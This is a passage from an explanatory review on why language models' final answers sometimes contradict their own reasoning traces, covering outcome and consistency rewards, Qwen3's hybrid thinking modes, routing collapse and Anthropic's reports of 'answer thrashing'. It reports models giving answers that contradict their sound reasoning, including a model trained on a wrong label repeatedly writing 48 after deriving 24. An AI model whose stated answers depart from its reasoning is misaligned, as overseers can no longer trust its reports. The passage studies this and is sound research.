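All three models recovered more often when the altered number was 101 too high than when it was 1 too high. They also recovered more often when the researchers had scrambled ten characters earlier in the text, which suggests that visibly unreliable reasoning influenced them less. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the problem or the working, and least often when the wrong number had already appeared twice.

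The one-policy reading predicts this, since the model seems to weigh the question against the trace and rely less on the trace when it looks wrong. Yee and colleagues argue instead that open and silent recovery have separate mechanisms, because the same change often affected the two differently. For GPT-4, larger errors made open recovery more common and silent recovery less common. But a single correction mechanism would produce the same pattern if the model were more likely to mention glaring errors. The study also didn't collect direct answers, so neither mechanism is necessarily the one that produces them.

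### Why an outcome reward permits mismatches

An outcome reward scores only the final answer, even if the reasoning trace concluded something else. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models*, measured this mismatch in models that answer questions about images and videos. On MMVU, a video benchmark, the GRPO-trained model Video-R1-7B produced a correct trace with a wrong answer on 18.4% of questions and a wrong trace with a correct answer on 2.5%.

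GRPO reinforces a correct final answer even when the reasoning before it is wrong. When a wrong answer follows correct reasoning, GRPO makes the whole response less likely, including the reasoning.

The reward by itself doesn't easily explain why wrong answers after right traces were seven times as common as right answers after wrong traces. When both the trace and the label are correct, a model gets more reward by following its trace, so training should discourage the contradiction. The model may have learned to favour certain letters or wordings on other questions, where doing so was rewarded. Training on wrong labels could also teach it to contradict a sound trace, as in the 24-and-48 illustration.

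Huang and colleagues also compared a model of their own before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO. The share of answers consistent with the trace fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU. Most of the inconsistency was therefore present before GRPO, when the model had only learned to imitate written solutions. Human reviewers also found drops, but they read only 50 responses per benchmark, and the drops were three responses on one benchmark and two on the other.

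### Rewarding consistency

Several groups have added a reward for answers that agree with the reasoning trace. *OS-Oracle* (2025), which trains a model to judge actions on a computer screen, gives extra reward when the model's verdict matches its reasoning. Huang and colleagues shuffle the answer options, give the model its own trace again and ask for a second answer. They give the largest bonus when both answers are right.

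Chen, Ge and colleagues (*GRPO-CARE*, 2025) trained a model to predict the next action in videos of everyday tasks. In one failure after ordinary GRPO, the model's reasoning suggested moving a ball to a golf tee, but its answer was to hit the ball with a club. Their method makes only correct answers eligible for a bonus. A slowly updated copy of the model estimates how likely each reasoning trace is to lead to its answer, and the bonus goes to traces that score higher than others for the same question.

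The audio study *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* describes a model that detected three telephone rings, wrote this in its trace, and then answered 2. The study's consistency reward counts the words that the trace shares with the answer and with the question. This measure is crude because a trace can mention an answer only to reject it.

| Study and benchmark | Consistency, outcome reward only | Consistency, with added reward | Accuracy, outcome reward only | Accuracy, with added reward |
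|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, MathVista | 81.3% | 87.5% | 70.4% | 71.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, MMVU | 79.7% | 82.8% | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, hardest video questions | 57.9% | 82.4% | 46.7% | 53.4% |
| *Incentivizing Consistent...*, MMAU | – | – | 74.6% | 75.2% |

Chen and colleagues' consistency figures cover their whole benchmark. Accuracy rose from 52.3% to 57.0% on one of the two easier levels and from 53.2% to 57.0% on the other.

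Accuracy rose with consistency in these experiments, but greater consistency may not have caused the improvement. Huang and colleagues' bonus also gives extra credit for right answers. Chen and colleagues removed a penalty that normally keeps the model close to its starting point, and another variant they tried raised consistency while lowering performance. The audio gain is only six questions out of 1,000.

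The complete audio method, which also rewards structured reasoning and penalises length, had a clearer effect on the gap between direct and reasoned answers. A model trained with only an outcome reward scored 74.6% with reasoning and 74.5% without it, while one trained with the full set of rewards scored 77.1% and 73.7%. Rewarding the reasoning process therefore improved reasoned answers but not direct ones. Making a final answer agree with the trace is a different goal from making it agree with the direct answer.

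### A direct answer, a slip or a misreading

A final answer may contradict the reasoning because the model reverted to its direct answer, made a copying or formatting error, or was misread by the judge. Misreading is the easiest of these to check, either by having people read a sample or by counting only traces that state their conclusion explicitly. The proverb study relied on explicit conclusions, so misreading is a less likely explanation for its 20 cases than for the low English rates in *Beg to Differ*.

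If the contradiction is a slip, a researcher can ask the model to answer again from the finished trace. *TrAC* (2026) gives the example of an equation whose trace ends at x − 2 = 8. The model first answers 8, the number it has just written, but gives the correct answer, 10, when asked again. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) finds that the final line alone keeps most of a trace's value for the answer, so misreading that line could easily change the result.

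Option letters cause another kind of mismatch between reasoning and answer. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the options but kept the trace, the model they had trained on written solutions chose the same option as before only 6 to 31% of the time, depending on the benchmark. They suggest that its traces often ended with a letter, which the model repeated even though it now labeled a different option. But letters can't explain every contradiction, because *The Chain Holds* still found a contradiction rate of 55.1% after removing the options and asking for a written answer.

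The wrong answers in that study are also more likely to have come from the user's message than from a separately trained direct answer. The model had first answered each question correctly, and the contradictions were concentrated in rounds where the user suggested a particular wrong letter. If a direct answer had been competing strongly with the trace, it should have shown up in the letter probabilities immediately after the trace, but the right letter usually had the highest probability there.

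To test whether the contradictory answers come from the model's direct answer, researchers would ask the same questions many times without reasoning and check whether the answers match. They would also need to know how often a slip would match by chance. Suppose Qwen 3's direct answer to the proverb questions was always the synonym, and 11 of its 14 contradictory answers were synonyms too. If slips fell evenly on the four wrong letters, at least 11 would match by chance about once in 25,000 times. But 56% of all Qwen's wrong answers were synonyms, and if slips followed that pattern, the chance would be about 7%. Fourteen cases are too few to settle the question unless nearly all match.

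None of these studies reports that comparison. *The Chain Holds* ran Qwen3-32B on the same questions with thinking off and released every conversation, so it has much of the necessary data.

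## Experiments that train both kinds of answer into one model

Researchers who build a hybrid model can vary how much training each mode gets and check whether the other mode changes. This tests the two-modes reading more directly than experiments on finished models do, because that reading is partly a claim about training.

No-think responses usually contain a worked solution, however, so most of these experiments compare long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with direct answers.

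### How Qwen3 became a hybrid

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team trained its first hybrid models. The two flagships, with 32 and 235 billion parameters, went through four stages after their initial training on general text.

In the first stage, the team fine-tuned them on long reasoning traces. It left out questions that an earlier Qwen model could answer correctly without a chain of thought, and discarded traces that were inconsistent with the answers that followed them. The second stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO on 3,995 questions with checkable answers. Over 170 training steps, the larger model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1 to 85.1.

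The third stage, called thinking mode fusion, added no-think mode by fine-tuning on a mixture of think and no-think examples. The think examples were successful traces that the model had written, so that it would keep the ability it already had. The no-think examples covered a wider range of tasks, including translation, creative writing and role-play as well as mathematics and code. A flag in the prompt, "/think" or "/no_think", set the mode, and every no-think response began with an empty thinking block. Some think examples had no flag, which made thinking the default.

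The fourth and last stage was reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task, including obeying the flags. In the team's own test of switching between modes during a conversation, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 88.7 after the third stage and 98.9 after the fourth.

| Qwen3-32B | Think, before fusion | Think, after fusion | Think, final model | No-think, after fusion | No-think, final model |
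|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| Spotting questions with false premises | 50.4 | 61.3 | 68.1 | 64.3 | 66.4 |

Think mode lost two or three points on the hardest mathematics and programming problems but gained a lot on questions with false premises. The Qwen team suspects that training on a broader range of tasks caused the losses. Interference from no-think mode could also have caused them, since fusion introduced the new tasks and no-think mode together.

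Fusion also had a side effect that fits the one-policy reading. Without having trained the model to do so, the team could stop its thinking at any point, insert a sentence telling it to answer now, and get an answer based on the unfinished reasoning. On four benchmarks, the largest model's accuracy rose smoothly as the thinking budget grew. A single policy that uses whatever text it has should behave this way, whereas two separate dispositions joined by a switch might fail when the reasoning is incomplete.

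The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes from the flagships instead of going through fusion. They were trained first to imitate the flagships' responses and then to match their token probabilities, as *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) also explains. Many outside experiments on hybrid models use Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B, so they test models trained this way.

The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes another way to build a hybrid. The developers took a weighted average of the parameters of a reasoning model and an ordinary one. The averaged model performed reasonably well, but it could mix up the modes, for example by leaving a thinking block unclosed. The developers fine-tuned it on examples of both modes to try to fix this.

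### Why Qwen separated the modes

In July 2025, three months after releasing Qwen3, the Qwen team went back to training separate models for immediate answers and for thinking. The first, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, had no thinking mode (Willison, 2025). The team explained that, after talking with users, it had decided to stop using hybrid thinking and to train the two kinds of model "separately so we can get the best quality possible" (quoted in Nebius, 2025).

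One of Qwen3's developers gives a longer account in the essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, where he writes that the main difficulty was the data. Business customers wanted short, cheap and predictable responses for jobs such as labelling and rewriting text, while a thinking model earns its reward by using more tokens and exploring alternatives. These aims conflict, and a badly chosen mixture of data makes the thinking bloated and the short responses less reliable. He admits that the team "did not get everything right". He also gives a commercial reason: many customers running large batch jobs had no obvious use for a combined model.

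The newsletter Interconnects came to a similar conclusion, that training a hybrid is harder than the convenience of running one model justifies.

Some outside test results also supported separating the modes. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), the largest original Qwen3 model did worse in no-think mode than the older Qwen2.5-72B, while its non-thinking replacement from July ranked first. But the Qwen team had also been revising its training data, so separating the modes may not have caused the improvement.

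Other developers were doing the opposite at the time. Anthropic introduced Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a hybrid and argued that reasoning should be built into a model rather than kept in a separate one. GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1 were also hybrids. Qwen seems to have returned to hybrids since then, because *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tests models from its 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 series in both modes. The reasoning settings on OpenAI's and Anthropic's current products don't show how the companies trained the models or whether they had the same difficulty with mixed data.

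### Reasoning that leaks into no-think mode

In a more controlled comparison, Wang and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an older model without a thinking mode, on 80,000 mathematics examples each. One version was trained only on long reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1, another only on shorter solutions, and the third, a hybrid, on a mixture of the two in a ratio of about five to four.

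The table includes a count of words that often accompany second thoughts, such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", across all of a model's responses.

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | MATH-500 reflection words | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think only | 86.66% | 4,341 | 99,149 | 33.33% | 12,325 |
| Hybrid, think mode | 86.12% | 4,539 | 105,655 | 29.33% | 12,615 |
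| No-think only | 53.10% | 430 | 0 | 2.33% | 583 |
| Hybrid, no-think mode | 77.42% | 2,971 | 64,622 | 5% or 23.3% | 854 or 5,744 |

On MATH-500, the hybrid scored 24 points higher in no-think mode than the model trained only on short solutions. But it also wrote almost seven times as much, and used 61% as many reflection words as in think mode. It was still reasoning at length outside the thinking block, so its higher score doesn't show that learning to reason had improved its short answers.

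The last row has two results for AIME because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The main table gives 5% and 854 tokens, which match an entry for a different model in the appendix. Another appendix table gives 23.3% and 5,744 tokens for a model whose other scores match this hybrid's. The second pair is probably correct because it also fits the long no-think responses on MATH-500.

Think mode was almost unaffected on MATH-500 but scored four points lower on AIME. AIME has only 30 problems, so four points is little more than one problem. The hybrid also trained on only about 44,000 long traces, compared with 80,000 for the think-only model, and that difference could explain the drop even if the modes don't conflict.

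Qwen3-8B leaks much less. On MATH-500, it used 646 reflection words in no-think mode and 83,703 in think mode. The counts were 184 and 12,184 on AIME, and 616 and 66,152 on GPQA. However, a judge found reasoning in nearly all of its no-think responses, as an earlier section described.

Counting reflection words can miss a lot of reasoning. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) modified Qwen3-4B so that think and no-think modes had separate paths through the network. On AIME, reflection words in no-think mode fell from 2.54 to 0.39 per answer, but answers grew from about 4,600 tokens to 5,600 and accuracy rose from 20.7% to 40%. The model was evidently still reasoning through the problems, but with fewer reflection words.

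If sharing weights had made the modes interfere with each other, separate paths should have improved both. Think mode rose from 92.0% to 94.8% on MATH-500 but fell from 61.7% to 60.0% on AIME, even though its AIME responses became almost three times as long. The experiment also had no comparison model with the same extra training and a shared path, so the extra training could explain the gains.

### Four changes to the training

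Wang and colleagues then looked for ways to keep no-think responses short. The next table shows how four changes affected Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned version of the same model. All figures are for no-think mode on MATH-500.

| Change in training | Tokens per response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 140,000 examples instead of 20,000 | 2,214 → 776 | 60.1% → 63.9% |
| Different questions for each mode instead of the same ones (40,000 examples) | 1,438 → 943 | 62.1% → 61.8% |
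| Two no-think examples per think example instead of about one (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 761 | 63.2% → 66.8% |
| Think examples first, then the mixture (80,000 examples) | 1,086 → 640 | 63.2% → 51.9% |

The benefit of using different questions is surprising. When the same question appears with both a long and a short response, the flag is the only difference between the two prompts, which should make its meaning easier to learn. The result was also less consistent than it appears in the table. With 20,000 or 80,000 examples, using different questions lowered accuracy by six or seven points, and it barely changed the length of Llama 3.1 8B's responses.

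Think-mode accuracy on AIME fell from 27.7% with a roughly equal mixture of think and no-think examples to 20.6% with four no-think examples for each think example. However, the total number of examples stayed the same, so the model also had fewer long traces to learn from.

Teaching reasoning first made no-think responses shorter at every data size. It also lowered their accuracy by 11 to 19 points, except with 140,000 examples, where accuracy hardly changed. The losses suggest that many of the right answers had depended on reasoning that leaked into the no-think responses.

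The final recipe combines two-phase training with 140,000 examples. Compared with training on 80,000 mixed examples, it cut no-think responses on MATH-500 from 1,086 tokens to 586 and reflection words from 5,917 to 522. The paper's claim that the recipe maintains accuracy holds on MATH-500, but on the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, no-think accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6% as responses became half as long.

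One test in the appendix, TruthfulQA, comes closer to measuring direct answers because the ordinary instruction-tuned models answered it in very few words. Its questions tend to draw answers based on popular misconceptions.

| Model family | Ordinary model, tokens | Hybrid in no-think mode, tokens | Ordinary model, accuracy | Hybrid in no-think mode, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 17 | 736 | 69.0% | 56.5% |
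| Llama | 9 | 1,257 | 49.5% | 41.0% |
| Phi | 25 | 159 | 75.0% | 67.0% |

In all three families, the hybrid's no-think answers were longer and less accurate. The hybrid training consisted entirely of mathematics, so the models may have become worse at these questions because they were trained on other material. A version trained only on short mathematics solutions would show how much of the loss came from the long traces.

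### The interference hypothesis

Wang and colleagues suggest that leakage comes from interference during training. In their account, the dense, powerful training signal from long traces dominates the updates and keeps the model from learning to be brief. Teaching reasoning first would reduce the problem because the model would only have to learn when to reason, not how, in the second phase. They call this interpretation plausible but say they have not tested it with an ablation that isolates the proposed cause.

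The imbalance in the amount of text is large. In the dataset that Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) built for *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, the average long trace is 11,877 units long and the average short solution is 692. The long traces make up 94% of the text when there are equal numbers of each, and 81% when there are four short solutions for every long trace. If every token counts equally in training, the short solutions get little weight in either mixture. Researchers could test the hypothesis by giving the tokens in short solutions more weight, so that both kinds of example contribute equally, without changing the examples or their order.

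Cao and colleagues also studied interference in the other direction, where training on short solutions affects long reasoning. They trained Qwen3 models on 1,500 long traces and between 375 and 6,000 short solutions. Think-mode accuracy tended to fall as the number of short solutions increased. The number of long traces stayed the same, so less training on reasoning can't explain this decline, although it could explain the one in Wang and colleagues' test.

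However, the two kinds of example differed in difficulty as well as length. The short solutions were for school word problems from GSM8K, and the long traces were for olympiad-level problems. A model might get worse at olympiad problems after training on thousands of easy ones, whatever style the solutions were in. Adding long traces for the same easy problems would have been a useful control.

The researchers also compared three training orders: long traces first, short solutions first, or the two interleaved. Interleaving gave the highest average accuracy in no-think mode, at 69.5%, and matched the best result in think mode, at 20.8%. Wang and colleagues preferred to teach reasoning first, which seems to conflict with this result, but they were mainly trying to shorten responses. In their MATH-500 results, mixed training also gave the higher no-think accuracy at every data size.

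### How one mode crowds out the other

The hybrids described so far rely on the user or developer to pick a mode, but other researchers have trained models to pick it themselves. *Native Hybrid Thinking Models* (Jiang, Wu et al., 2025) describes a model that decides whether to think based on the user's query. Reinforcement learning is a natural way to teach this because it can reward good choices, but it often leaves the model using the same mode for every query.

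To see why, suppose the first token of each response selects the mode. Let m be the probability of choosing think mode, and let A and B be the average rewards in think and no-think mode. The expected reward is

J = mA + (1 − m)B.

If m is the logistic function of a score s that training can adjust, then the slope of J with respect to s is

m(1 − m)(A − B).

Suppose A is 0.8, B is 0.7, and the model starts by choosing each mode half the time. The slope is positive, so the first updates make thinking slightly more likely. The model then makes more attempts in think mode, so most updates to its responses improve that mode. A rises while B barely changes, so the advantage of thinking grows and the next updates favour it more.

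When m reaches 0.99, only about 8% of groups of eight attempts contain even one no-think response, so no-think mode gets almost no training, even on questions where it could have become good enough. The factor m(1 − m) has also shrunk to about 0.01, so a later change in the rewards would take a long time to reverse the choice of mode. A stable mixture of modes would require A and B to stay exactly equal.

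*Learning When to Think* (2026) calls this routing collapse and says it is stronger in small models that have learned long reasoning from larger ones and whose outputs vary little.

If the reward counts only correct answers and thinking is at least as accurate as answering immediately on every question, always thinking is the best policy. The collapse is a problem only if the developer also values short responses, in which case the reward has to include that value.

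Adding a bonus for short responses can push the model too far the other way. A different paper, also called *Learning When to Think* (2025), begins with a simple scheme for its method, AutoThink. A right answer earns 1 point with thinking and 2 without. A wrong answer earns nothing with thinking and loses a point without. If accuracy is a with thinking and b without, the average rewards are

a with thinking, and 2b − (1 − b) = 3b − 1 without.

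Skipping thought therefore earns more reward on average whenever b is greater than (1 + a)/3. If the model is right 90% of the time when it thinks, the threshold is 63%, so this scheme can favour a mode that is almost 27 points less accurate. That might be acceptable for a question on which speed matters. But if the model learns one habit for all questions, it will also skip thinking on the hard ones. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) reports such a case, in which a model quickly stopped thinking altogether, however complex the question was.

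### Keeping both modes in use

One remedy is to change the reward when a mode becomes too common. AutoThink measures the share of thinking responses in each training batch and reduces the reward for whichever mode is overrepresented. The 2026 method makes the model try each of its three modes during a warm-up period, limits how often each can occur, and penalizes imbalance.

The two-mode example shows how such a penalty works. Subtract (λ/2)(m − ½)² from the expected reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If A and B stay fixed, the new objective is highest at

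m = ½ + (A − B)/λ.

With A − B = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the model settles at thinking 70% of the time. If it drifts to 80%, the penalty outweighs the extra reward and pushes it back. The model keeps making attempts in both modes, so both can keep improving. But the 70% partly reflects the developer's choice of λ, and doesn't mean that 70% of the questions need thinking. The penalty also applies to the batch as a whole, so the model has to learn from the rewards which questions need thinking.

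Another remedy is to train the choice of mode separately from the response, as *Thinkless* does. A long trace contains thousands of tokens, but only one of them selects the mode. After training, the *Thinkless* model answered simple questions briefly and used long reasoning more often on AIME problems. *AdaThinking-E* gives the mode-selecting token its own training signal, which regulates the token's entropy.

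*AdaptThink* (2025) rewards the model for skipping thought as long as accuracy doesn't drop. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, it also uses importance sampling to keep exploration balanced. Importance sampling draws attempts from a chosen distribution instead of the model's own, then weights each attempt to correct for the difference. Training can therefore include many attempts without thinking, even if the model would almost never make them on its own.

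*Learning When to Think* (2026) reports that AdaptThink and AutoThink each roughly halved the length of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses without lowering accuracy. AdaptThink's own experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters and trained them only on mathematics, though the trained models also did well on MMLU.

### Competition in training and competition over an answer

In routing collapse, the mode the model uses more often gets more training and improves, while the other falls behind over thousands of attempts. But in any single response, the model selects one mode and continues from there. A model whose no-think mode has collapsed will think about every question, but the collapse would not cause it to reach 24 in its reasoning and then write 48 as its answer.

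Leakage doesn't require two competing answers either. It shows that a strong habit of reasoning can override an instruction to be brief, but not which answer the model prefers. A single policy trained mostly on long traces would probably leak too, because it would carry their style over to similar questions with a different flag.

Wang and colleagues report average accuracies for each mode, so their results can't show whether a particular no-think answer ever reappears in think mode after a trace that supports a different answer. To test this, researchers could modify the experiment by training a hybrid to give a chosen wrong answer to certain questions in no-think mode, and training its think mode only on sound traces for other questions. They would then ask the first set of questions in think mode.

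If the model wrote sound traces in think mode but then gave the wrong answers planted in no-think mode, the training would have changed its final answers in think mode without changing its reasoning. To test whether the no-think format mattered, a second model would learn the same wrong answers after short, sound-looking traces. If the planted answers appeared in think mode equally often in both models, the likely cause would be a learned link from question to answer, which a single policy can also have.

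### Training direct answers on reasoned conclusions

Developers can also make direct and reasoned answers agree on purpose. One method is to have the model reason about a question many times, discard the traces, and train it to give the resulting answers immediately. This is a form of distillation, in which one set of outputs serves as training material for another. With p and q again standing for the direct and reasoned answer distributions, it minimises

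−Σ q(y) log p(y),

while holding q fixed. The expression is smallest when p equals q. This objective therefore contains what the outcome reward lacks, a reason for the direct answer to match the reasoned one. It also needs no answer key. If developers train on only the most common reasoned answer, the direct answers can even become more consistent than the reasoned ones.

Qwen3's distillation instead trained the smaller models on each mode separately, so their no-think responses imitated the flagship models' no-think responses. This transfers ability between models without turning long reasoning into immediate answers.

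Training a model to give its chain-of-thought conclusions as direct answers later saves tokens on similar questions, but it also copies the mistakes in the reasoning. On the artificial grammar task, for example, perfect distillation would make GPT-4o's direct answers as inaccurate as its reasoned ones. Developers with an answer key can avoid much of this by training only on correct conclusions, though the direct answers would still include no reasoning that someone could check.

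A harder problem is that the network may be unable to compute the answer in one pass. A model trained to say where a ball ends up after a series of swaps among five cups could memorise the examples and still fail on a new or longer series. Agreement between the two kinds of answer on the training questions is therefore a poor measure of success, and developers need to test the model on questions it has not seen.

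Removing the steps gradually makes learning easier. The developer first trains the model on complete traces, then deletes the first step from each and continues training. After the model adapts, the developer deletes another step, and so on until only the answer remains. At each stage, the model has to learn to do only one more step internally while still writing out the rest.

Even so, the number of layers limits how many sequential steps the network can perform internally. For long calculations, accuracy should start to fall as the trace shrinks, and the developer can stop there and keep a short trace. The experiments by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that tasks on which the trace contributed little should lose the least accuracy.

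## Answer thrashing in the training of Claude models

Researchers could test whether two answers compete inside a model by planting a wrong answer during training and checking whether it returns after sound reasoning. Anthropic seems to have run a version of this experiment by accident. Its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes training episodes in which the model worked out one answer, wrote another, noticed the mistake and then made it again. Anthropic calls this answer thrashing and had also observed it in Claude Opus 4.5.

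The evidence comes from Anthropic, which chose the transcripts it published. Outside researchers can't check it against the training records or the model's activations.

### The triangle problem

The transcript in the card is about the area of a triangle, which the model calls S. The correct area is 24 square centimetres, but the label was wrong, so the model got a higher reward during training for answering 48.

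The excerpt starts near the end of the calculation, at −½S = −12. Multiplying both sides by −2 gives S = 24, but the model writes S = 48, adds a tick, and remarks that getting 48 is interesting. It then redoes the multiplication, gets 24 and confirms it. In the next line, it gives 48 as the final answer.

The model then writes, "I keep writing 48 by accident." After an apology, it gives 48 again and corrects it to 24. It suggests that a demon has possessed it and that it should accept 48 and move on. After changing its answer twice more, it writes in capitals that it will type 48 because its fingers are possessed. The final solution multiplies both sides by −2, gets S = 24, and in the next sentence gives the area as 48.

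The first 48 appears within the algebra, as the wrong result of a one-step calculation, so the wrong number interfered with the reasoning as well as the final answer. The last 48 is weaker evidence of a conflict, because the model had just written that it was going to type 48. The middle of the trace is better evidence, because there the model writes 48 immediately after complaining about writing it.

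Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and suggests that training had created a conflict between the model's correct reasoning and an answer it had internalised. In the earlier illustration with the same two numbers, the conflict is between a learned link from the problem to 48 and a derivation of 24.

The reward could also have encouraged the thrashing, since rewarding a response that ends in 48 reinforces the complaints before it as well as the answer. Anthropic doesn't report whether thrashing on the triangle problem became more common during training.

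### Tracing 48 back to the question

Anthropic used two interpretability tools on this transcript. Both rely on the model's activations, which are hard to read directly because each number helps represent many different things. Researchers therefore train a second network to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items, called features, from a very large dictionary. They name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active and the words it makes more likely. A "say 48" feature, for example, makes the model more likely to write 48.

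An attribution graph traces how features contributed to a particular output. Researchers first replace parts of the network with a substitute built from features, which approximates the original. They then run it on the text while holding fixed the pattern of attention, which controls how information moves between tokens. This makes the influence of one feature on another roughly linear. If a feature is active at strength a, and its connection to a later feature or to the score of an output token has weight w, its direct contribution is

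a × w.

The researchers calculate these contributions throughout the network, discard the small ones, and follow the large ones backwards from the output.

Anthropic traced the model's "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active during the problem statement, so the model was already representing the wrong answer before it had written any reasoning.

However, the substitute network used to build an attribution graph doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the graph doesn't show why attention moved information from one token to another. To confirm that a feature matters, researchers usually suppress it and check whether the output changes. Anthropic's account of the triangle problem doesn't mention such a test or report how much of the score for 48 came through this feature.

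The second tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Anthropic gave it the activations at one token of the problem statement. Its explanations included the phrase "the standard answer is 48" and described the model as recognising a classic geometry problem.

An oracle can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the activations. In this case, an oracle that had simply solved the problem should have produced the correct answer, 24, rather than 48. However, the oracle may have memorised the same error. Researchers often build an oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they are studying, and a copy of Opus 4.6 might associate the problem with 48 however little information the token contained. The oracle's output would then still be evidence that training had taught the model the wrong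 answer, but not that the answer was present at that token.

The results from the two tools support each other. Unlike the researchers in the earlier probe experiments, Anthropic started from an answer that contradicted the reasoning and traced it back to the question. But it did this for only one transcript and doesn't report what the tools found on problems with correct labels.

### Thrashing on variable names

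In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported answer thrashing in that model's training too. It estimated the rate at around 0.01% of transcripts, about 70% lower than in the training of Opus 4.6. This implies a rate of roughly 0.03% for Opus 4.6.

These figures probably leave out some related cases, because Anthropic's description of thrashing includes the model recognising its mistake and trying again. A model that derived 24, wrote 48 and stopped would have the same conflict between reasoning and answer, but would count as an ordinary mismatch of the kind discussed earlier. Anthropic doesn't explain the lower rate in Mythos Preview, which could mean that fewer wrong answers intruded or that the model recovered from them more easily.

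Mythos Preview usually recovered and completed its task or gave the user the correct answer. Occasionally it gave up trying to avoid the wrong answer and returned an empty result, such as an empty list, which was neither the answer it had worked out nor the one it kept writing. The model may have been responding to the failed attempts already in the trace, as the one-policy reading would predict.

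Anthropic also revised its explanation. It had previously attributed thrashing to wrong labels, but Mythos Preview also thrashed on other things, including variable names in code. In an invented example, a program needs a variable called "total_cost", but the model writes "total_price", notices the error, and writes "total_price" again. This could happen even if no one had labelled a wrong name as correct. Anthropic concluded that the cause may be the memorisation of sequences in general, not just answers.

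The broader explanation has less evidence than the original one. For the triangle problem, Anthropic knew that the label was wrong and traced the answer to the question. For the variable names, Anthropic infers memorisation from the range of situations in which thrashing occurred. It doesn't describe tracing any of those names to a feature or finding the sequence in the training data.

### A second mode, a memorised string or a loop

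The simplest explanation for the triangle transcript is that the model got stuck repeating itself, since every complaint about writing 48 adds another 48 to the text for it to copy. The published excerpt contains thirteen instances of 48 and six of 24 before the boxed final answer. Anthropic cut the transcript in seven places, so the full counts are probably higher.

Repetition doesn't explain how the episode started, though. The "say 48" feature was active during the problem statement, before the model had written anything it could repeat. Anthropic doesn't print the problem, so its wording may include a 48. A pure loop should also become harder to leave with each repetition, yet Mythos Preview usually recovered. Repetition could still have kept the thrashing going after something else started it.

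A chance slip is even less likely to explain the triangle case, because the model wrote the same wrong number many times and training had rewarded that number.

On the two-modes reading, the 48 is the model's direct answer, which reappeared because the reasoning had never removed it. Consistent with this, the answer was available from the question alone, it persisted after the model had derived a different one, and the model repeatedly described it as unintended.

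But Anthropic doesn't report Opus 4.6's immediate answer to the triangle problem. It would probably answer 48, as in the earlier illustration. Even then, the training wouldn't necessarily have created a separate way of answering. If the model reasoned during its training attempts, as it does in the transcript, the reward strengthened its tendency to write 48 *after* a trace. A link from the problem to 48 could then affect both immediate answers and answers after a trace within a single policy.

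The variable names are harder to explain with the two-modes reading, because a model that keeps writing the wrong name partway through a program isn't choosing between a direct and a reasoned answer. A strong memorised sequence could cause both this behaviour and the trouble with 48, so it is the better explanation if the two kinds of thrashing have the same cause. They may have different causes, because Anthropic grouped them by how they look in the transcript.

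On current evidence, a memorised answer, possibly reinforced by repetition, best explains the triangle transcript. Researchers could suppress the "say 48" feature while the model reads the problem and see whether 48 disappears from both its direct and its reasoned answers. They would then need to suppress features for common direct answers on other problems. A similar effect there would suggest that the model has a general way of answering directly rather than one memorised number.

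### Similar behaviour in later models

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) includes a training transcript that could easily be mistaken for answer thrashing. In it, the model decides which internet addresses a program should treat as local. It chooses "localhost" and ".localhost" and calls the decision final, then adds ".local" and calls the new decision final, swears, and eventually returns to its first choice.

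In the Opus 4.8 transcript, the model repeatedly revises its decision on a matter of judgement, and each new version of the answer follows from the latest decision in the trace. In the triangle problem, by contrast, the model repeatedly confirmed that the area was 24 and still wrote 48. The Opus 4.8 transcript can therefore be explained without a memorised answer, although the two traces contain similar outbursts.

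Frustration of this sort was fairly common early in Opus 4.8's training. A judge model classed 22% of the training episodes as frustrated, compared with 18% for Opus 4.7. Sustained uncertainty and swearing had declined by the end of training. Anthropic hadn't penalised the model for expressing either, so it believes the uncertainty and frustration themselves had decreased.

A closer match appeared in deployed copies of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), the company had been developing safeguards to stop people from using the model to build competing language models. The first version altered Claude's capabilities as it ran. Early prototypes made its reasoning fail repeatedly, and the model's apparent distress was "qualitatively similar" to answer thrashing.

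This case has a different cause from the triangle problem, because Anthropic's safeguards were interfering with the model while it worked. Repeated failure can therefore produce text that resembles thrashing even without a wrong label or a memorised answer. Such behaviour can also occur outside training, though in this case only because of an unusual intervention. Anthropic says that the version of the safeguards it launched did not increase apparent distress, and it later replaced that version with one that passes the request to a less capable model.

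### Features for panic, frustration and mistyping

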